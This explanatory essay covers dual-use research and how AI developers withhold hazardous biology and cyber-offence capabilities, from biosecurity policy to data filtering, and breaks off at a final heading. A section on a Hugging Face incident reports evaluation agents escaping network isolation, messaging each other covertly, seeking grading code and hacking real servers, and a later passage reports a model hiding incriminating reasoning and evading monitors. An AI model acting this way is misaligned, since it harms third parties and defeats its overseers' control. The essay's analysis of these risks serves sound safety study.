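# Dual-use research and the withholding of hazardous AI capabilities: how developers handle biology and cyber-offence

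## What is dual-use research, and how was it handled before AI?

Dual-use research is research that can serve both a beneficial purpose and a seriously harmful one. A study of how a virus spreads may help vaccine makers, but it may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. A program that finds flaws in software is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in through them. Companies that build large AI models now face the same difficulty, because some models have hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially help cause severe harm in biology or in attacks on computers. Developers respond by withholding these capabilities from some or all users, whether by leaving them out of training, blocking them, limiting who gets them, or keeping the whole model back. Biologists and computer security researchers were arguing about withholding long before that, and they developed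 very different practices.

The label "dual-use" covers knowledge, tools and skills, which spread in different ways. Knowledge, such as a gene sequence or the description of a software flaw, can be written down. It is easy to copy, and nobody can take it back once it is shared. Tools are equipment, materials and programs. A government can license a laboratory machine and a seller can check who is buying it, but a program is as easy to copy as a text. Skill is the ability to carry the work through when something goes wrong. People mostly get it from practice and from working beside someone who already has it, so a published method is still some way from a finished weapon. An AI model contains knowledge, serves as a tool, and supplies some of the skill when it works out why an experiment failed.

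### Biology: from review to a funding ban

The modern debate in the United States starts with the National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee that wrote it. American law already controlled who could possess the most dangerous pathogens, but the committee found that no national or international body had the authority to ask, before an experiment began, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit. It listed seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective; make a pathogen resistant to drugs, more virulent, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or harder to detect; or turn a pathogen into a weapon.

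The Fink committee proposed reviewing such projects rather than banning them. A researcher would flag the project on a form that institutions already used for genetic engineering work, and a local biosafety committee would review it. About 400 of these local committees had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Hard cases would go to a national committee and possibly to the NIH director. The Fink committee wanted even less government involvement in publication, which it left to scientists and journals. It refused to endorse a category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it thought vague labels would scare researchers away from defensive work, which it considered a bigger danger than the occasional harmful paper. It also conceded that American rules would offer little protection unless other countries adopted them.

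One of the Fink committee's recommendations led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which faced its hardest case in 2011. Two teams funded by the American government, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread from person to person. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta that September. The Fink committee had asked for review at the planning stage because researchers have often talked about their work by the time a paper reaches a journal.

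In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that *Science* and *Nature* should publish the two papers only with the details needed for replication removed. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the security risk. The board could only advise, since it had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. Even so, there was then no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded work after submission, as *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records that the board still intended the details to reach people with a legitimate need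 to know.

By the end of March 2012 the board had reversed itself. Flu researchers had declared a 60-day pause on the work, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries had called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts with more information about how well the altered viruses spread, and concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said the board also changed its position because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* published its in June.

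This is one member's account, but if Berns was right, the compromise failed at least partly because no office could check who was asking. AI developers who now give vetted users fuller access have had to set up such an office themselves.

The US government wrote its first policy on this kind of research in 2012, another for research institutions in 2014, a third in 2017 for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and a fourth in 2024 to replace them. The 2024 policy was barely put into practice. President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that called for a replacement, and two days later NIH (2025) rescinded its instructions for applying the 2024 rules. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous by giving it new or stronger properties. That June, NIH announced that it would end its support for such work by foreign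 entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend its support for the rest, with no exceptions. The order's deadlines for new rules then passed with nothing published, which the magazine Reason (2025) criticised in September.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The list covers vaccines, drug resistance, virulence, transmissibility, host range and detection, as the Fink report did, and adds making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research on the list would have been reviewed in 2004 but now cannot receive federal money. If a project only might lead to one of the outcomes,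 a single independent board must determine that it falls outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy governs federal funding, so a laboratory that takes no federal money is only strongly encouraged to follow it, and the government acknowledges that stopping private work would need new legislation. Agencies may also continue to fund purely computational research, including building models and using them to design novel biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity takes part. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The policy therefore changes very little for a company that trains a model on biology with its own money. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

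The American Society for Microbiology criticised the policy, saying its broad definitions would hamper the country's response to outbreaks. The society's strategy chief told CIDRAP that the money should go into safe facilities and training instead of a prohibition (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of tighter rules worried that vague wording would make it unclear what the government would fund, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

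The timetable is also inconsistent. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November 2026, while another gives them 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027.

### Computer security: tell the maintainer first

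Security researchers faced the question of publication far more often than biologists, because people find software flaws every day. In the 1990s, many reported flaws to the companies responsible and heard nothing back. Some began posting full details on public mailing lists, reasoning that companies would fix the flaws only if they were embarrassed. The companies objected that this helped criminals. Coordinated disclosure grew out of that dispute. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer, or to a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maintainer confirms the flaw and writes a fix. The two sides then agree on a date to publish the fix and a description of the flaw together.

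A flaw that the maintainer does not yet know about, and so has no defence against, is called a zero-day. Once researchers report it, a deadline for publication puts pressure on the maintainer to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maintainer releases a fix in time, Project Zero withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. Security researchers therefore withhold information from the public for only weeks, and they share it with the maintainer, who can fix the flaw.

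A software maintainer can sometimes ship a fix within days, after which the published flaw endangers only those who have not installed it. Biology has no comparably fast fix. Once a journal has published details of how to make a virus more transmissible, nobody can recall them. A vaccine takes months at best, and then billions of people need it.

That last group can be large. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to computers around the world, including those of British hospitals, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Much industrial and medical equipment runs old software that its owners seldom or never update, and attackers can study a fix for clues to the flaw. Biology still differs, because the danger from a software flaw does fade, though unevenly, while a biological danger may not fade at all.

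### GPT-2, and what developers do now

The first well-known case of withholding in AI was over machine-written text, rather than biology or cyber-offence. In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

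Some researchers called OpenAI's delay a publicity stunt, and others welcomed it as practice for models that would be really dangerous. The delay did little harm and probably prevented little. Its weakness was that OpenAI had not said beforehand what evidence would count for or against release, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned anything relevant to that decision during the months of waiting.

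Developers have since added a second stage to how they train models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of a vast body of text and code, and its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) are adjusted a little after each error. Nobody picks the facts it should learn. It absorbs some chemistry and programming because these help it predict text about chemistry and programs. In the second stage, post-training, the developer deliberately shapes the model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. This teaches it to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and to get better at particular skills such as repairing code. GPT-2 had only pretraining and could not refuse requests, so OpenAI had little to decide except whether to release it.

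Developers can now offer a model without handing it over. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the parameters on its own servers and let customers send in requests, and most of the leading American developers have since done the same with their strongest models. A company that runs the model itself can check what people ask, block some requests and cut off a customer. It loses these options with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

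Developers have also begun to state in advance what would make them hold back. They do this in safety frameworks, published documents that set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. The company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It uses this to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and then tests how close its models are to it. OpenAI, for example, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The thresholds for biology and cyber-offence differ between companies.

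The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies still largely choose their own thresholds, and all twelve frameworks provide for later revision.

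## How does training a model on hazardous skills differ from making it more capable in general?

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. But when a developer wants to withhold a skill, how the model would acquire it matters a good deal. A developer can choose not to give a model extra training in biology. It is harder to make a model that is excellent at programming but bad at finding software flaws, because the two skills overlap so much.

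Some hazardous skills are a by-product of general training, while others come from training meant to make a model better in one field. A developer can also train a model to refuse less without changing its skills, which is easy to mistake for added ability. Developers can also privately train a model to be harmful, to find out how dangerous a misused copy could become.

### Skills that arrive with general training

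In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this ability comes from the model's reasoning and its skill at agentic coding, in which a model works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of ordinary coding tasks. Those scores fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the model could also have practised security tasks during training.

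Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make an earlier OpenAI model better at computer attacks and examined why it still failed. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model lost time to slow programs, misused its tools, failed to use hints and abandoned working approaches too soon. Training that fixes these problems will help with any long software project as well as with attacks.

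OpenAI again saw agentic coding and cybersecurity skills improve together in August 2026. Its tests of Astra, a general model then in development, showed significant advances in both, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer that wants its models to get better at programming but not at cyberattacks therefore has to withhold the hazardous skills mostly after training, by blocking requests or limiting access.

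### Specialised training in biology

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-Rosalind, a series of models, for drug discovery, genomics and related work in biology. It launched the series in April 2026 for vetted research organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 past scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at producing new sequences. These rankings somewhat overstate the model's performance because they count only the best of ten attempts.

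The June version gives a clearer idea of how much the specialised training added, because OpenAI made it by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, on life-science data. The gains were fairly modest for a purpose-built model. The score for help with real laboratory procedures rose from 55.8% to 63.2%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Scores rose only from 25.1% to 27.5% in medicinal chemistry and from 20.4% to 21.6% in long genomics analyses, although the specialised model used 31% less text for the genomics work.

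According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI did not specifically train this version on virology or on making biological threats. It still matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge biological risk, the exception being a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. So leaving out the most dangerous subjects did not make the specialised model clearly safer than the general one. As OpenAI expected, the specialised model did worse on some of these tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing on its answers.

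Besides training GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on extra data, OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious ones. If it scores higher than GPT-5.5 on a sensitive test, some of the difference could therefore come from answering questions that GPT-5.5 declines.

### Fewer refusals or more skill?

A model that refuses to use a skill still has it. Wallace and colleagues showed this by testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it always refused. A copy retrained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%. The researchers also cut refusals of unsafe requests to close to zero without lowering the model's score on a general science test.

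OpenAI has released several cyber variants of its models to vetted defenders, and they differ in whether they add skill, reduce refusals or do both. GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April 2026, does both. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities and with fewer capability restrictions". For example, it can analyse a compiled program for flaws without the source code. The announcement included no scores comparing it with the ordinary GPT-5.4, so it is hard to tell how much skill the training added.

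The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not intend to make it much more capable. It also warned customers that the preview would not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

OpenAI gave an example in which a user asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw. GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards refuses or offers defensive checks instead. With the looser safeguards for approved defenders, it writes the demonstration but will not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try it on a live system. GPT-5.5 is able to write the demonstration under both sets of safeguards, but only the looser set permits it.

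In June OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version that was "more permissive and more capable", as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. OpenAI called the preview "permissive-only". It reported that the full version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain of 3.8 points means the new model failed on about a fifth fewer tasks.

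An attacker who jailbreaks the public GPT-5.5 gets, at best, roughly what the permissive-only preview offered. A jailbreak can't supply skill that OpenAI added only to the full version, so a stolen account for that version would give an attacker more capability.

### Training towards harm to find the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained private copies to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. They did this because tests of the released version would have revealed little about what a determined attacker could turn it into by retraining it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI never released the retrained copies.

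To get an idea of the absolute danger, the researchers compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. To estimate the marginal risk, they also tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, three open-weight models that people could already download.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by a single point. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually not by much. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The extra cyber training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

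Results differed between the two fields because most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from web browsing, which did little for cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. OpenAI had also already trained the model extensively on general agent tasks, which left less for the extra training to improve.

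According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

This seems a much better basis for a decision than counting how often a model refuses. It still has gaps, most of which Wallace and colleagues point out themselves. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them and overestimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But they may also have missed the worst case, because their cyber training data included no real zero-days and an attacker might get further in biology by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out.

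They also warned against judging each release only by comparison with existing models. Successive releases could each add a little risk and together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level, without any single release appearing to be the cause.

### Why the two fields learn at different speeds

Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many attempts, so it works best where scoring is fast and takes few resources.

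Computer security suits this kind of training well. A practice task can hide a secret string, called a flag, inside a target program. An agent that returns the flag has probably broken in, and a computer can check the answer immediately. ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks. Security work also consists largely of reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it fails, which programmers do every day.

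Biology has no equally quick check, because somebody has to do the experiment. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI calls biological experiments "costly and iterative" and notes that errors compound from step to step. A ten-step project succeeds about 11% of the time if each step works 80% of the time, and about 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. OpenAI therefore suspects that the danger will jump only once a model is fairly reliable at each step. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, it set the threshold for concern at 50% correct.

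Developers mostly rely on written tests, which take a lot of expert labour. For one OpenAI test, scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, then invented realistic mistakes for a model to diagnose. After checking, the test had 156 questions, three for each of 52 procedures. A correct answer shows that the model agrees with an expert, but nobody has tested whether the fix works in an experiment.

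Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology is also specialised. OpenAI has another set of questions that a person could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. A model will not pick up such knowledge by learning to program.

The contrast has limits, because computer models of proteins and DNA can score a new design immediately. OpenAI used some of these to test how well GPT-Rosalind-5.5 designs DNA, and it fell well short of the level OpenAI had set as significant, which was beating a free design program 80% of the time. These scores are predictions, so a design that scores well can still fail in the laboratory.

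General models have also become hazardous in biology without specialised training. OpenAI began treating one as High in biology in July 2025, about seven months before it did so in cybersecurity. Written knowledge and patient explanation may be enough to help a novice, which is the concern behind the High threshold in biology. Ratings in cybersecurity then rose faster. In June 2026 OpenAI still judged GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to be below Critical for biology, but by September it had placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. This is consistent with quick feedback mattering most for advanced skills, though the comparison is loose because the thresholds in the two fields measure different things.

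### The Hugging Face incident

Automatic scoring rewards whatever earns the score, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns it in an unintended way. The shortcut is usually harmless, such as looking up the answer on a public website, but a model that is good at breaking into computers can take more dangerous ones.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problem began during training in May. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on an internal service.

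One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled an outage of the service in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and the cyber evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and their means of communication.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions elsewhere. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% came from those 198. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

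Most of the agents had already worked out the flags they needed from material online. Many carried on because the published version of the test also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not help them.

Training seems to have encouraged the agents' attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to carry it out. OpenAI found that, over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code and tested the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack, which is fair, since the agents were also working on apparently impossible tasks with no acceptable way to stop.

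OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. The gpt-oss researchers had good reason to remove refusals for the same purpose. A model can therefore be at its least restricted inside the company testing it, and withholding it from the public does not reduce the danger this creates.

OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times less likely. It also concluded that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests itself on an incident it had already studied closely, so the results may be flattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

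### The pause and the new conditions

After discovering its role in the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let work resume case by case. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

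On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and its safety framework had already committed it to pausing if a model reached Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for acting.

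OpenAI set several conditions for further work:

- Code written by a model must run in a more isolated environment, and one break-in should no longer open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, must be encrypted to make theft harder.
- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. For Astra, this covers every use of tools.
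- Astra and similar models must pass an evaluation of whether they behave as intended before staff can use them internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this condition along with the encryption.

If a monitor raises a top-priority alert, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company under competitive pressure would have a reason to cut such a substantial expense.

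OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that safeguards at this level must cover both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Unauthorised actions can happen during development, before the model has any outside users.

Other developers did not necessarily follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

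Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's changes to training helped. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and the next incident may look different.

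The monitoring may also become less reliable. It depends partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra can control this text better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks without getting caught, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

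## Can hazardous knowledge be left out of a model?

A model that refuses a dangerous question may still have the answer in its parameters, which is how Wallace and colleagues could get more hazardous knowledge out of gpt-oss by retraining it. Two other methods target the knowledge itself. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses what it knows about a subject. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Filtering is harder to undo, at least in biology. But a developer has to do it before paying for the training, and most of the evidence comes from small models and harmless stand-in subjects.

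### Unlearning, the earlier approach

Developers train models on so much web text that they can't know everything in it, and they may discover a hazardous skill only after training. Unlearning is meant to remove such a skill without retraining the model from scratch. *ConceptGuard* (2026) explains that unlearning uses two collections of text, a "forget set" on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" covering what the model should keep. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to erase the influence of the forget set while preserving performance on the retain set.

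The simplest technique, gradient ascent, runs pretraining in reverse by adjusting the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the next word of a text. A more refined technique, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever it processes text from the forget set.

To test whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge, researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote them to test knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind but harmless to publish. Each question has four answers, so a model that doesn't know the subject should score about 25% by guessing.

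Unlearned knowledge tends to come back. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied one unlearning method to a model with 800 million parameters and then trained it a little more on the forbidden subjects. About half a million tokens per subject (a token is a word or part of one) mostly reversed the unlearning. The knowledge can apparently return without an attacker, too. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail once someone compresses the model to four bits per parameter, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware.

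Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary and ways of reasoning, so an adjustment meant to remove the first also degrades the second. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "concept bleeding". *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution", which seems a fair assessment.

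### Filtering the training data

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on removing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model. A classifier scored every document in the training data for harmfulness. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents, then tested both on hazardous and ordinary knowledge. A stricter threshold removes more weapons knowledge but also starts to reduce the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology.

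No labelled collection of documents existed for building the classifier, so Chen and colleagues had AI models write harmful and harmless examples. A large Claude model was the best at telling these apart, but running it over all the documents to be filtered would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller model. When they used the large model as a second check on the small one's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the invented ones. A classifier's score on artificial examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will filter.

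With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a one-third reduction, which sounds like a lot for 2.9 points. The calculation subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

- without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- share lost: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting chance is right, since a model with no knowledge would still score 25%. But the calculation also magnifies small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anything from about a quarter to two-fifths. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with. If both models chose at random whenever they couldn't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered model about 8%.

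The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. The experiment shows that filtering can remove some hazardous knowledge with little loss of other abilities, but not whether the knowledge that remains is enough to be dangerous.

### Does the gap survive further training?

A model trained without any text about a subject can still learn it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models to find out how much further training this would take.

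Their filter has two stages. The first looks for words from a list that an AI model compiled from 24,453 biology documents associated with WMDP. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to raise concern, so they pass without further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training. For most of the training data, though, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total. This must have removed a lot of ordinary biology.

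The team also made WMDP harder to game by dropping questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and by adding a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the added version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The main alternative to filtering was circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Further training on just Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This is good evidence that circuit-breaking had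 hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept it out.

However, training on 305 million tokens takes little computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 for someone with the right text and the skill to use it. Filtering is durable only compared with the alternatives, and this limit matters most for open-weight models.

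*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines both approaches and aims to make the missing knowledge more expensive to restore. It interleaves training on filtered data with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. At one billion parameters, models trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as models trained with filtering alone. A twentyfold increase would raise a $100 cost to only $2,000, but the cost may be far higher for a large model.

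### Finer filters and larger models

A document on a harmless subject may contain a few hazardous sentences. If developers keep the document in the training data to avoid losing its useful material, those sentences stay in too. Even a small amount of such text may affect what a model learns. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but the model learned some basic French from stray phrases in them.

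Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data. Their classifier judges each token in context, since "virus" can belong to biology or to computing. The most effective version replaced the unwanted tokens with a blank marker and left the rest of the document in place. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

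They measured the effect as a "compute slowdown", which compares the computing a filtered model used with what an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model with token filtering, an unfiltered model would have needed about one seven-thousandth as much computing. With document filtering, it would have needed about a thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked a question in plain language, one answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

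The figure of 7,000 describes how much more slowly a model learns to predict medical text, which the filter directly interferes with. It doesn't mean the model is 7,000 times less useful to a patient or an attacker. Medicine is also a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so it is probably easier to filter out than hazardous biology, which is a narrow part of biology.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method. At the largest model size, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* found a tenfold advantage for document filtering. The two teams studied different subjects and compared filtering with different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but document filtering may not always beat unlearning by a wide margin.

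Most encouragingly, filtering worked better on larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement depends on the specialised text that the filter removed. The trend might still reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model could learn a hazardous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and the strongest public models are much larger than any in these experiments.

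Labelling mistakes also weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, though this sacrificed some ordinary knowledge.

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't necessarily make it harder to control. Rathi and Radford's token-removal model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary questions. It only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar, without recognising the question as dangerous. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

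### Who filters

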